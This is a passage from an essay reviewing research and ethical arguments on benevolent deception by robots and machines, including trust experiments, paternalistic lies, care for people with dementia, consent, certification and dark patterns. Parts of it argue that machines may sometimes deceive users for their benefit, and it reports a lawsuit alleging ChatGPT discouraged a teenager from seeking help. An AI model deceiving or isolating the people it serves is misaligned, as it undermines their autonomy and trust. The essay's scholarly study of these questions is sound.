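Twenty people did the experiment in a laboratory and 341 did it online. After the warning, 45% of the people in the laboratory and 31% of those online kept to the limit, compared with 11% of people who drove without the assistant. Some said they obeyed because the robot seemed to know more about the situation than they did.

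Trust fell whatever the robot said afterwards, and no apology fully restored it. In the online experiment, the bare "I am sorry" limited the damage best. Among the replies that admitted the lie, the explanation did best. (Esposito and colleagues' review appears to reverse two of these results. It gives the 11% as the share who broke the limit, and its text associates the bare apology with the lowest trust, although its table describes a difference in how much trust changed.)

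The bare apology probably worked because people assumed that a sensor had failed, much as the students did when the robot announced the wrong result at rock-paper-scissors. If so, the trust it saved depended on a second false belief. A driver who blames a faulty sensor may obey the next police warning once the manufacturer says the sensor is fixed, but a driver who knows that the robot invents police to slow people down can decide whether to ignore the warning. A company that looked only at trust scores would have a reason to keep drivers from finding out.

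Whether the lie was benevolent is debatable. Driving slowly made a crash less likely but delayed a dying passenger, and the robot mentioned only the driving in its explanation. Esposito and colleagues class the lie as neither helpful nor harmful to the driver. Participants might have been more forgiving of a lie that clearly helped them.

The experiment recorded people's speed while they still believed the warning. After they learned the truth, they filled in a questionnaire about trust but did not drive again. The lie changed how fast people drove, and discovering it changed their opinions, but the experiment did not test whether those opinions would affect their driving. People who say they distrust a satnav often keep following it.

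### A robot that withholds an ice cream

Turkish ice cream sellers entertain customers by offering a cone on a long rod and pulling it away as they reach for it. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that does the same with an imitation cone. They recruited 91 people but lost one person's data to an equipment failure, leaving 90 for analysis. Each participant experienced both a straightforward handover and a teasing one, in random order. None of them knew beforehand that the robot would play tricks.

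In the teasing version, the robot bounced the cone from side to side, twisted it out of reach, swung it through arcs and waved it in the air before offering it again. Participants rated this as more pleasurable and engaging than the plain handover, but they trusted the robot less and felt less safe. All these effects were large. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in ratings is associated with the type of handover, was 0.45 for pleasure and 0.50 for both reliability and perceived safety. Researchers usually consider 0.14 or more large. Ratings of the robot's ethics and benevolence also fell, but by less.

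The lower ratings for reliability seem fair. A robot that pulls things away is bad at handing them over, so someone who had just watched it do this would be right not to let it pass them a kettle. Trust fell here to match the robot's behaviour. A designer who wants people to rely on a robot only when it is reliable shouldn't treat every fall in trust as a problem.

Participants also felt less competent after failing to grab the cone, and rated the robot as slightly more competent. Feeling less competent may be part of the joke at an ice cream stall, but it would be a poor result for the stroke patients who used Brewer's rehabilitation robot, some of whom already feared failing.

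The robot teased three groups for different lengths of time, which made no clear difference to the ratings but may have affected what people would pay. The group teased longest would pay an average of $9.87 for an ice cream from the teasing robot and $4.59 for one from the straightforward robot. But answers varied widely, and across all the groups, teasing made no difference to the price people would pay.

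This deception also differs from most benevolent deception because people discover it almost at once. Someone reaches for the cone, expecting to get it, and a moment later finds they've been tricked, which is what makes it funny. When a rehabilitation robot under-reports effort, its designers hope patients never notice. People's enjoyment of a trick they discover almost immediately is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to learning that a machine had misled them for six weeks.

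### Finding out later

No experiment in Esposito and colleagues' review follows people through a long benevolent deception, its discovery and the months afterwards. The reviewers call for research on long-term effects and note that deception for the deceived person's benefit has received little attention. They also found few studies of robots that mislead by leaving something out. This gap matters because a care robot could do most of its deceiving that way, for example by not telling someone where their husband is.

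Experiments on repeated mistakes offer some indirect evidence. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes work by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot violated people's trust several times and then tried apologies, denials, promises or explanations. None of these fully restored trust, but the robot kept committing new violations, so trust may not have had time to recover in between. These results also concern violations in general, and people may forgive a clumsy robot more or less readily than one that lied to them out of kindness.

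Most of the studies that Melo Cruz and colleagues cite found that people who knew a robot had deceived them trusted it less and were less keen to deal with it again. The whack-a-mole game was the exception. In another study they cite, trust fell when a robot merely said it could lie, although participants never found out whether it could. Rogers's 2024 dissertation, *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, examines robots that lie to benefit others, including the aftermath of deception and how people deal with deceptive machines over time.

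A more direct test could use the rehabilitation robot. Researchers could give patients distorted feedback for several weeks, tell some of them halfway through that the bar had been understating their strength, and compare them with patients who had known from the start. The most useful measures would be things patients do, such as whether they turn up the following week or still push as hard. Researchers could also check whether patients trust the therapist's assurance that a sore wrist is safe to exercise, since the therapist had let the machine mislead them.

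People's reactions to discovering the lie could depend on whether it understated or overstated how well they were doing. A patient who learns that they are stronger than the screen showed may forgive the therapist quickly, because the discovery is partly good news. Someone who learns that a robot praised their wrong answers loses both their trust in the robot and their belief that they were doing well.

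## Benefit and harm as tests of permissible deception

The usual defence of a benevolent deception is that it does the deceived person good and nobody much harm. As an argument, it runs:

1. The deception leaves the person better off.
2. No honest method would do as well.
3. The false belief does no other serious harm, to that person or to anyone else.
4. The deception is therefore permissible.

The second premise is needed because honesty is the default. *Justifying Clinical Deception* (2023), a comment on Abram Brummett and Erica Salter's framework for deciding when doctors may deceive patients, agrees that deception is sometimes appropriate. But honesty is a prima facie duty, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it, so the burden of proof falls on the deceiver. A designer who could have achieved the same result honestly cannot meet that burden.

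The argument also assumes that good results can justify deceiving someone. Kant held that lying is fundamentally wrong, as Arkin notes in Technology and Society. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think lying sometimes has value. A follower of Kant could therefore accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion.

### Who decides what counts as a benefit

Designers usually have to guess what is good for their users. In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) tested how people react to lies based on such guesses, in seven experiments with 2,260 participants. They call a lie paternalistic if the liar means to help but has to make assumptions about the other person's interests. Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts* gives the example of telling a friend who is trying on unflattering clothes that she looks beautiful, when she might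 prefer to know the truth before she pays for them. But most people agree that a bride benefits from hearing that she looks beautiful on her wedding day.

Most of the experiments used a game. Participants learned that another player had seen the result of a coin toss and would send them a message saying "heads" or "tails". They then made their own choice, and their prize depended on whether they chose correctly. Only the other player knew what the two prizes were, and could lie to steer them towards the prize for a wrong choice. Afterwards, participants found out the result of the toss and what both prizes had been. (The other player was really a computer.)

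*A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) reports how participants in games involving a lie rated the other player's moral character on a seven-point scale. In some games, a wrong choice won two lottery tickets and a right one won only one, so the lie was plainly a favour. In others, the prizes were different but about equally attractive, such as a 50% chance of $1 and a 25% chance of $2.25.

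| Experiment | Effect of the lie | Rating after the truth | Rating after a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (192 people) | Two tickets instead of one | 3.99 | 4.54 |
| First | A different gamble | 4.94 | 3.62 |
| Third (534 people) | Two tickets instead of one | 4.50 | 4.70 |
| Third | $10 today instead of $30 in three months, or the reverse | 5.40 | 3.67 |

People clearly disapproved of lies based on guesses about their preferences. It is less clear that they thought better of someone who told a plainly helpful lie than of someone who told the truth, since chance could explain both differences. In the third experiment, however, they felt happier and more grateful after the helpful lie.

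People resented a lie even when the liar had correctly guessed which prize they wanted. In the fourth experiment, 223 people first said whether they would prefer $10 immediately or $30 in three months. A lie lowered their satisfaction with the prize by about the same amount whether or not it got them the one they preferred. But the lie probably did not cancel the whole benefit, because people who got their preferred prize through a lie were slightly more satisfied than those who got the other prize honestly (5.30 against 4.75, a difference that just missed statistical significance).

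Explaining the lie did not help much either. In the fifth experiment, participants could take away some or all of the other player's possible $10 bonus. They took an average of $1.97 after a lie and $1.23 after the truth. Some participants had received a message from the other player, who claimed to have only been trying to get them the outcome they would want. The message improved their opinion of the player a little, but they took just as much money.

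In the sixth experiment, 388 people read stories about liars such as Jill, who falsely tells a friend that the salad is her favourite dish at a restaurant. People judged the liars more kindly when they already knew what the other person wanted, for example when Jill and her friend had discussed the friend's wish to lose weight (4.54 against 3.99).

These lies were told by people, over small prizes or in stories, so they are only indirect evidence about machines. But they suggest that a designer should ask how certain it is that users want the benefit. Nearly every stroke patient wants a stronger hand, so a rehabilitation robot that under-reports effort is similar to the game with two tickets. A bank that understates customers' balances to make them save assumes that they would rather have money later than now, so its case is much more like the choice between $10 today and $30 in three months.

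### Designers who also gain

Designers who profit from a deception have a reason to believe that it helps people. Philosophers disagree about whether the designers' self-interest makes the deception wrong. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) report that Sorell and Draper consider robotic deception wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone into serving the deceiver's own interests. Sharkey and Sharkey instead judge deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, regardless of intent.

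Suppose a charity gives lonely people a robot that seems to love them. Their relatives assume the robot is good company, so they visit less often. Nobody acted selfishly, so Sorell and Draper's condition gives no reason to call the deception wrong. Sharkey and Sharkey would count the lost visits against the deception.

Sorell and Draper's view can also rule out a deception that Sharkey and Sharkey's might permit. A gym might install machines that under-report effort so that members work harder, get fitter and renew their subscriptions. On Sorell and Draper's view this is wrong, because the gym is manipulating its members for money. Sharkey and Sharkey would first ask whether it harms anyone.

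The charity example favours judging by harm, because an unvisited parent is just as lonely however kind the charity was. The experiments on paternalistic lies also count against the view that only selfishness makes deception wrong. Lupoli reports that in the second experiment, participants learned that the other player had nothing to gain, but still rated liars at 3.50 for moral character, compared with 5.26 for truth-tellers. People's resentment doesn't prove that a lie was wrong, but they evidently object to more than selfishness.

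Judging deception by its harm is difficult because someone has to predict the harm. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that leaving babies with robots for long periods could damage their attachment to the people who care for them. Since nobody could ethically test this on babies, they rely on evidence from neglected children in Romanian orphanages and from Harry Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys raised with only wire or cloth "mothers". This is good evidence about extreme deprivation, but weak evidence about the effects on a child who plays with a robot for an hour after school. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that such risks are speculative. With so little evidence, whether a use is permitted depends mostly on who has the burden of proof, and they would make manufacturers prove that sensitive uses are safe.

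The designer's motive is still a reason for caution. The false reading benefits both the gym and its members as long as it makes people fitter, but the gym could use the same software to understate members' progress and sell them personal training. A designer who profits may be right that the deception helps users, but someone with no share in the profits should check that claim.

### Whether the truth would do any good

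A deception is easiest to defend when the truth would hurt and the person could do nothing useful with it. *Community standards of deception* (Levine, 2022) found that people consider deception ethical, and want others to deceive them, when it prevents "unnecessary harm", which Chicago Booth explains as pain that brings no learning, growth or other long-term value. For example, a colleague who is about to give a presentation and has no time to change gains nothing from hearing that his suit fits badly, though he could have picked another suit if he had heard the evening before.

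In one of Levine's experiments, participants considered a manager with a list of employees to lay off within the next month. An employee on the list drops in on a Friday afternoon and asks for news about the reorganisation. Just under 23% said the manager could lie. When they learned that the employee was getting married the next day, 52% said so. Nearly half still objected, perhaps because the wedding made the truth more painful that afternoon but no less important in the long run.

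Levine identified eight kinds of situation in which most people accept lying. Three concern the listener, who may be emotionally fragile, near death or likely to be confused by the truth. Two concern timing, because a lie at that moment helps someone save face in public or concentrate on something important. In the other three, the lie is about something subjective, trivial or beyond the listener's control. Most participants approved of deception when the truth would hurt a lot and had little lasting value, whether they imagined themselves as the liar, the person deceived or an outside judge.

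People can be too quick to decide that the truth is useless. One participant would rather hear that a beloved dog had died peacefully in its sleep than that a negligent driver had killed it. But an owner who knew the truth could report the driver.

Even when the truth is useless, the second premise may fail, because an honest method can include tact or silence. Levine's manager could tell the employee that nobody will discuss the reorganisation until later. This works only if the manager tells everyone the same thing, since an employee who has just heard the manager reassure a colleague will guess what the silence means. People who withhold negative information can also come across worse than those who disclose it, as sometimes happened in research that Lupoli cites.

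Designers have less excuse for deception than a manager who must answer an employee on the spot, because they can spend months looking for an honest alternative and can apply the same policy to every user. One honest alternative for a rehabilitation display is Brewer's truthful feedback on patients' progress.

The premise that "no honest method would do as well" should probably be stricter. If honest feedback made patients 19% stronger and false feedback made them 20% stronger, the premise would be true, but one percentage point seems a poor reason to mislead patients for six weeks. If honesty is the default, deception should have to do substantially better than any honest method.

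### Harm to other people and to trust

A deception can harm people it does not deceive. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that robots which seem to understand the world will get jobs they cannot do. They ask whether a robot minding a child could distinguish between scissors picked up for a craft project and scissors about to go into a toaster. If a father wrongly believes that it could and goes out to the garden, his false belief puts his child in danger. Designers therefore need to consider both the user and everyone who depends on the user's judgement.

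False beliefs about a robot's feelings carry other risks. Someone who thinks a robot is their friend may tell it things without realising who else will hear them. A company could also use the friendship to sell products. These harms can occur even if the robot cheers people up, so evidence of better moods is not enough to satisfy the third premise.

Deception can also damage trust in machines generally. Arkin warns in Technology and Society that people may no longer be able to believe their own intelligent devices. Widespread deception might cause this, though one exaggerated progress bar won't. If patients hear that rehabilitation machines under-report effort, someone using an honest machine may ignore its warning that they are pushing too hard. The clinic that used the false display gets the benefit, while some of the harm falls on patients elsewhere.

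A deception meant to stay secret can still damage trust, because therapists, engineers and perhaps relatives have to know about it, and any of them may tell a patient. Secrecy also makes the deception hard for outsiders to check. How far distrust of one machine spreads to others is uncertain, so this harm is difficult to weigh against a definite gain such as a stronger hand. Designers should still give it some weight, especially when the display also gives safety warnings.

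### Whether a pleasant delusion can be a benefit

The first premise assumes that people can be better off for believing something false. In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) argues that this is a mistake in the case of robot pets for lonely older people. Sony was then advertising its robot dog, AIBO, as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow argues that most of the important benefits of such a pet depend on its owner mistaking it, consciously or not, for a real animal. This means giving in to a kind of sentimentality that violates a weak duty to oneself to see the world accurately. On his view, designers who encourage the delusion also act unethically.

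Sparrow also argues that a real dog can share a walk with someone because it experiences the walk too. It can get hungry, so feeding it is kind and neglecting it is cruel. A robot dog feels nothing, so looking after it tenderly is not kind to anyone. On this view, the owner feels companionship but has no companion, and it would be wrong to count companionship among the benefits.

In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno (2016) argues that affection for robot pets need not be sentimental. The argument draws on an old puzzle about why people have real feelings for fictional characters. Someone who cries at a film knows that nobody has died, and the owner of a robot dog can likewise enjoy its welcome without believing that it missed them. This is a good defence of owners who know what they have bought, but it doesn't justify deceiving people, because those owners are not deceived.

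Danaher's ethical behaviourism would be a more direct answer to Sparrow, since under it the owner might not be deluded at all. But it is no easier to defend for AIBO than for other robots whose engineers programmed their behaviour.

Another reply is that other considerations can outweigh the duty, since Sparrow calls it weak. To a frightened person, an afternoon without fear seems more important than an accurate view of a toy. It would also be strange to criticise someone with advanced dementia for failing in a duty they can no longer carry out, but this doesn't excuse designers and carers, who can see what the robot is.

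Sparrow's objection applies much more to benefits that depend on a false belief than to those that outlast it. A stroke patient who finds out that the screen was wrong still has a stronger hand, but someone who finds out that a robot never loved them loses the love they thought they had. Calm falls somewhere in between. Sparrow accepts that a warm, furry robot might one day relax people as stroking an animal does. A care home could reasonably count this calm as a real benefit even though the animal is artificial, but it should not claim to have given the resident a friend.

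A later paper, *In the Hands of Machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), makes an objection that doesn't depend on any duty to see the world accurately. Sparrow and Sparrow predict that economic pressure would lead care providers to replace human contact with robots, which would harm older people. This claim concerns the third premise, and care homes could test it by recording how much time staff and visitors spend with residents before and after a robot arrives.

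### A trapped man and a widow

Suppose an earthquake has trapped a man under a collapsed building. He is panicking, and his movements could bring down more rubble. He asks a rescue robot whether his brother is alive. The brother is dead, but the robot says it has no news yet.

This deception seems permissible. The man almost certainly wants to survive, so the robot hardly has to guess at his interests. He can do nothing for his brother, and an answer such as "I'll tell you later" might reveal the truth. He needs to hold the false belief only until he is safe, when a person can tell him what happened. Future victims might hear about the lie and stop believing robots that say they have no news of their relatives. That would be a real harm, but they would still have good reason to follow a robot's instructions about how to get out.

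Maria's case is much harder. She is a widow with Alzheimer's disease, and her robot tells her that her husband is coming home. If she heard that he was dead, she might grieve as though for the first time, forget, and ask again the next day. Telling her the truth looks very much like causing unnecessary harm in Levine's sense. Yet some people would want the truth even then. Unless Maria once said what she would prefer, the lie is also paternalistic in Lupoli and colleagues' sense.

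The robot might not need to lie. It could say, "He isn't here. Tell me about him." This would leave Maria's false belief in place, but it would not give her a reason to expect him that evening. If talking about him comforts her, the promise that he is coming home does not satisfy the second premise. If only the promise calms her, it might be justified on a particularly bad night, provided she doesn't then wait up for him.

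Letting the robot decide alone which answer Maria needs risks trusting its understanding too much, a danger Sharkey and Sharkey warn about. A carer who knows her could choose the words instead and check an hour later whether she has gone to bed.

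## Consent, disclosure and outside approval as tests

Suppose two stroke patients use a rehabilitation robot that under-reports their effort, and both gain the same amount of hand strength. One agreed at the start to use a display that might mislead her, while the other was never told. The second patient has a complaint that the first does not. A test based only on benefit and harm can easily miss this difference.

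In *Robot lies in health care*, Matthias (2015) bases the criteria for permissible deception on trust and autonomy. Matthias considers people who know little about robotics and overestimate what machines can do, such as older people who talk to a care robot, and argues that deceiving them can be permissible and, in some cases, "even morally indicated".

Autonomy is a person's ability to run their own life. False beliefs usually reduce it, because people who have the facts wrong can't choose well. But a deception that helps a patient regain the use of a hand may increase autonomy overall, because the patient can then button a shirt and perhaps live alone. Concern for autonomy therefore doesn't rule out every deception. It counts most against those that affect people's decisions, and it is a strong reason to ask people before deceiving them.

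Patients believe a medical display largely because they trust the clinic. A clinic that withholds some figures from patients should therefore tell them which figures they can rely on.

### Agreeing before, afterwards or only in theory

A runner might ask her trainer to cover the treadmill's speed display because she slows down whenever she sees a high number. She then doesn't know her speed, but she has no false belief about it. If she instead lets him set the display to read one kilometre an hour too low on some days, she will sometimes have a false belief, but one she has agreed to. She doesn't know on which days the display is wrong, but she knows the size and purpose of the error and can end the arrangement.

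A clinic could ask its patients for consent in much the same way, by explaining that the screen will sometimes understate how much force they exert, that a therapist will watch the true figure, and that they can ask to see it at any time. A patient who signed a form that mentioned only "adaptive feedback" would not have consented to being misled.

Advance consent is weaker when the person who gave it can no longer withdraw it. A woman newly diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease might ask her carers never to remind her that her husband has died, then years later demand to know where he is. Her earlier request is better evidence of her wishes than a carer's guess, but a robot that treated it as final would override the only preference she can now express.

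Approval afterwards comes too late to guide the decision to deceive. A patient with a stronger hand may say she is glad the clinic misled her, but nobody knew she would say so when the treatment began. Patients who thought they were making no progress and stopped coming won't be there to ask. Designers can't count on approval either, since participants in Lupoli and colleagues' coin-toss experiments resented lies even when the liar had correctly guessed which prize they wanted.

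Often users haven't agreed to be deceived, and the designer supposes that they would agree if asked. A clinic could check this by asking former patients whether they would have wanted the false display. If 95 out of 100 said yes, that would be good evidence, but the next patient might be more like the other five. Since the clinic can ask each new patient, it has little excuse for guessing. Supposed consent is easier to accept in an emergency, as with the trapped man who asks a rescue robot about his dead brother. Asking his permission to deceive him would reveal that his brother is dead.

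### Bok's publicity test

The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed another test in her 1978 book *Lying*. Someone who wants to deceive should ask whether their reasons would convince a public of reasonable people, including those who might be deceived. Bok thought liars were poor judges of their own lies because they see the good they intend and overlook the harm. Asking a colleague with the same interests may not help much.

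A practice can pass this test even if each instance stays secret. Police forces openly defend their use of unmarked cars, for example, without telling drivers which cars are unmarked. A clinic could likewise use a notice to tell patients that some exercise displays understate effort, explain why, and invite them to opt out. It would not have to announce each false reading.

The test deals well with some of the harder commercial cases. A bank that understates customers' balances so that they save more could hardly explain this in a leaflet, because customers would object or add the missing money back. A hotel would have similar trouble defending thermostats that display the wrong temperature. Both might sincerely believe their customers were better off.

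A practice can pass the test without the consent of everyone it affects. Even if nearly everyone finds it reasonable, it may still mislead someone who hates it, which is why the clinic's notice needs an opt-out. The test is also hard to apply in dementia care, where many of the people deceived could not follow the debate. Their relatives could speak for them, but may also benefit from a quieter visit. People who have recently been diagnosed might be better judges, since they can still argue and will have to live with the result.

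The test is also easy to pass if designers only imagine the public's reaction, because they tend to imagine a sympathetic public. A company that is confident of its reasons can publish them and see what its customers say.

### The audience at a magic show

Another defence is that users have already agreed to be deceived, as a magician's audience does. Tognazzini (1993), an interface designer who worked at Apple and performed magic as an amateur, compares the two crafts in detail in *Principles, Techniques, and Ethics of Stage Magic*. He points out that a magician who secretly makes a spectator pick the seven of diamonds is acting ethically, because both sides have a "tacit understanding" that there will be sleight of hand, but that doing the same thing in a poker game later that night would be cheating.

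The trick is the same in both cases, so the difference is what the other people know. Tognazzini applies this to computers that seem human. A magician plays a supernatural character, and a computer may similarly present a warm, intelligent character, provided that people understand it as a character.

This is a good standard, but many people subject to benevolent deception have not agreed to it, as a magician's audience does by buying a ticket. Tognazzini notes that spectators at a magic show try to catch the magician out, whereas software users are not suspicious unless a program has let them down before, which further weakens the comparison. A stroke patient watching a force display is much closer to the software users, and is more like the poker player than the magician's audience.

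Even a clear disclosure may fail to inform people. Tognazzini recalls Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which was "peppered with disclaimers, but nobody heard them". Accounts of the panic among listeners may exaggerate its size, but disclosure does fail in dementia care, where someone may hear that a cat is a robot and forget it within hours.

People may also agree to an illusion without agreeing to what happens when it fails. In one of Tognazzini's examples, a computer tells its user that it has sent a document to the printer when it has only stored the document in its own queue. The false message is harmless until the queue jams and the user takes a working 100-pound printer to the repair shop.

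Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, gives users a larger role in the illusion. The paper first develops Tognazzini's position into an ethics of honesty, in which designers create an illusion but make sure people know it is one. Robots on the market generally fail this standard because their sellers advertise the illusion without revealing how it is produced.

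Coeckelbergh then questions the contrast between illusion and reality. Someone who chats to a companion robot helps to create the companionship, so designer and user are "co-performers" who share responsibility for what happens. On this view, people should ask whether the performance is good for those involved, rather than whether the robot's affection is real. They might accept a robot friend for an adult, for instance, but not for a young child.

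Asking whether a person consented to an illusion is worthwhile, but it can't replace asking whether they were deceived. People can agree to take part in an illusion only if they know it is one, so checking for consent still requires distinguishing what they believe from what is true. They also need some awareness of the illusion to share responsibility for it. The woman who kept food and water for a switched-off robot cat certainly took an active part, but it would be unfair to hold her partly responsible for her own mistake.

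In *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, Natale (2024) gives a more sceptical account of willing users. Natale uses "banal deception" for illusions that are so much a part of ordinary technology that people stop noticing them. Films make still pictures appear to move, and voice assistants speak in ways that encourage people to imagine a personality. People actively exploit their own capacity to be deceived because they enjoy the film or find the assistant easier to use. But their sense of control is often illusory, and Natale does not consider banal deception harmless.

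Film audiences know that they are watching a projection, so the apparent movement doesn't give them a false belief about it. Natale also discusses social media users who underestimate how much data a platform collects about them. They are wrong about something that matters, and their enjoyment of the platform doesn't show that they agreed to be misled. Followers of online celebrities fall in between. Many know that an influencer's account is carefully constructed, yet still feel it shows the real person.

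Narwane applies Natale's idea to chatbots, arguing that people help produce the deception by filling gaps in a chatbot's behaviour with their own social expectations. Narwane concedes that calling users complicit may seem harsh, and cites a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT became his main companion and discouraged him from seeking help from people around him. Narwane notes that children are less able to resist or control this kind of involvement.

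Someone can therefore help to create a false belief without consenting to it. A lonely person who tells a chatbot about their day takes part in the conversation but has not agreed to be misled. Narwane treats users' participation mainly as an opportunity to protect them, for example by teaching them about the effect or adding friction to the conversation. The paper also recommends audits that follow conversations over time, since a single screenshot would not show someone becoming dependent.

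### Whether the benefit survives disclosure

If people must know about a deception before they can agree to it, designers need to find out whether it still works once people know. Liu and colleagues tested this with 24 drivers, aged 21 to 27, in a virtual-reality simulator. Each driver turned left across the path of a self-driving car. In one condition, the car had no external display. In another, a display always showed the car's true intention, either to go first or to give way. In the third, the display followed the researchers' game-theory model, which could make it show a false intention.

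Half of the drivers were warned in advance that the display might give false information, and the other half were not. After each condition with a display, the drivers rated their trust in it from 0 to 10.

| Drivers | Trust in the truthful display | Trust in the possibly false display |
|---|---|---|
| Not warned | 8.25 | 8.08 |
| Warned | 5.17 | 4.58 |

The warning reduced trust far more than the deception did. Unwarned drivers trusted the two displays about equally, which suggests that they didn't notice any false signals. Warned drivers gave a low rating even to the display that gave no false signals, which was reasonable, since they couldn't tell which display they were looking at.

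To assess safety, Liu and colleagues measured the time between one vehicle passing the point where their paths crossed and the other reaching it. A longer gap makes a collision less likely. For unwarned drivers, the average gap was 2.80 seconds without a display, 3.27 with the truthful display and 3.40 with the possibly false one. Most of the improvement came from having a display at all. The deceptive version added only 0.13 seconds, and such a small difference among 12 drivers is weak evidence that deception improved safety.

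The researchers expected the warning to make driving less safe, but it did not. With the possibly false display, warned drivers left about the same gap as unwarned ones, and with the truthful display they left a larger one. They probably drove more cautiously because they did not know what to believe. However, warned drivers and the car took longer to get through the junction than unwarned drivers did, and longer with a display than without one.

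A more encouraging example from medicine suggests that a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, can help even when patients know what they are taking. Doctors had long assumed that it works only if the patient believes it is a real drug. In 2010, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 80 people who had irritable bowel syndrome. They told those given placebos that the pills were inert but that placebos could produce real improvement. By the end, 59% of those who took the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who got the same attention from staff but no pills.

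Patients knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so some reports may have been affected by disappointment at getting nothing or by a wish to please. The trial also didn't compare open placebos with secret ones, so it can't show how much of the effect disclosure removes. Still, the result makes it harder for a doctor to argue that patients have to be deceived.

Rehabilitation displays fall between these two cases, since distortion still works on people who know about it, though probably less well. This may be because a distorted bar and a familiar pill act partly through habit, and habits don't disappear when someone explains them. By contrast, a driver has to believe a car's false signal to act on it. Similarly, the promise that Maria's husband is coming home would hardly comfort her if the robot added that it sometimes says this to calm people down.

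Disclosure can therefore show how much a benefit depends on the false belief. If a disclosed version works nearly as well, the designer has little reason to keep the secret. If it doesn't work at all, the designer needs some other form of consent, and a general permission given weeks earlier may be the only kind available. The designer can still tell people afterwards, but by then they have no chance to refuse, even if they learn the truth within seconds, as they did with the ice-cream robot.

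### Who could approve a deception

*Ethically Aligned Design*, published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional and standards body, calls for outside approval of deception by systems that recognise, express or influence emotion. It states that such deception "may be acceptable" when it benefits the person deceived and not the system itself, and gives rescue work and the care of children or older people as examples. The designer must provide a "logical and reasonable justification", and an external authority, such as a licensing body or regulator, should certify it.

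The recommendations are not official IEEE policy. The committee behind them included Arkin, its founding co-chair, and Robert Sparrow, who had condemned robot pets as a form of deception, so the cautious wording may be a compromise.

An earlier draft of the chapter, IEEE's *Affective Computing*, had a further condition: deception "must follow an opt-in strategy", and users must know the contexts in which a system may deceive them. The runner's agreement with her trainer would meet this condition, but almost no deception in dementia care would. The later edition drops the condition and leaves open whether the "non-consensual nature of deception" should restrict its use, so a regulator could certify a deception that nobody had agreed to.

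Like Shim and Arkin's taxonomy, the first condition covers the machine's gains but leaves out its manufacturer's. An authority applying it literally could approve a companion robot that cheered up its owner while persuading them to renew an expensive subscription.

University ethics committees already review deception in experiments. They typically ask why an honest design would not work, and expect researchers to tell participants the truth afterwards. This is a useful model, but people may live with a care robot for several years, whereas an experiment may last an hour, and it will never be possible to explain the deception to some of the robot's users.

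Medical regulators could probably oversee a rehabilitation display that distorts its figures. The manufacturer could state the largest permitted distortion and provide trial results, and the regulator could require regular periods of truthful feedback. Inspectors would need access to both the true and the displayed figures. *Ethically Aligned Design* recommends something similar for emotional therapy systems, which may hide their workings from users in some contexts but should let responsible parties inspect them.

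A robot that talks is much harder to certify, because nobody could review in advance everything it might say to Maria, and a software update could change its answers overnight. A regulator might instead approve limits, such as a ban on false statements about medicines or about when relatives will visit. Someone at the care home would still have to decide whether a permitted lie suited a particular resident. A small local panel could do this, preferably including someone who doesn't work for the home or save time when residents are quiet.

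Any of these authorities would also need a standard to apply. *When is Deception OK?* (Bakir, Bennet and colleagues, 2024) describes work on an IEEE recommended practice for AI systems that imitate empathy, and lists the acceptability of deception among the questions with no easy answer.

Certification also makes it harder to keep a deception secret. If a regulator publishes its decisions, as it should if outsiders are to check them, patients can look up which machines under-report effort. Keeping the decisions confidential would protect the deception's effect, but the public would have to trust a regulator whose approvals it can't see. A public register would at least identify those machines, so patients using one that reports effort accurately would have less reason to doubt it than the warned drivers in Liu and colleagues' study had.

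## Where benevolent deception ends and dark patterns begin

A regulator that certified benevolent deceptions would have to avoid certifying dark patterns. This could be difficult, because the same design can serve either purpose and researchers disagree about what a dark pattern is.

### From Brignull's list to the research catalogues

Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) quotes his definition of them as tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to", such as buying something. Brignull's aim was more to campaign against these tricks than to classify them. In *Part 3: Types of deceptive pattern*, he recalls choosing memorable names to publicize the problem, and calls the result "more of a rallying cry to action". One of these names, "roach motel", refers to a service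 that is easy to join but hard to leave.

In 2018, Colin Gray's research group collected examples that people had posted on Twitter and sorted them into five strategies:

- nagging, which repeatedly interrupts people
- obstruction, which makes a task harder than it needs to be
- sneaking, which hides or delays information that people would want
- interface interference, which makes some options easier to notice than others
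- forced action, which demands something extra before people can continue

Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, later compared 262 entries from researchers' and regulators' lists and reduced them to 65 types. They reclassified nagging as a kind of forced action and added a strategy called social engineering, which covers pressure such as false claims that a product is about to sell out. Baroni, Puska and Pereira (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*, counted 126 types in articles published up to July 2022, including four kinds of delay. The difference between 65 and 126 probably reflects how finely people divide the subject more than how many tricks exist.

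Baroni and colleagues found 47 different definitions of dark patterns in 97 articles, only 20 of which mentioned the designer's intention. They consider intention crucial because it separates a dark pattern from an anti-pattern, a design that is bad because the designer was inexperienced. Gray and colleagues instead define dark patterns as designs that impair people's ability to make autonomous and informed choices, "regardless of the designer's intent".

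### Dark patterns that tell the truth

Brignull now prefers the term "deceptive patterns", but many of the designs listed as dark patterns deceive nobody. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes some dark patterns as deceiving people and others as manipulating them, covertly or overtly. Mathur and colleagues point out that some published definitions require a trick or deception, but the accompanying lists include designs that are entirely open.

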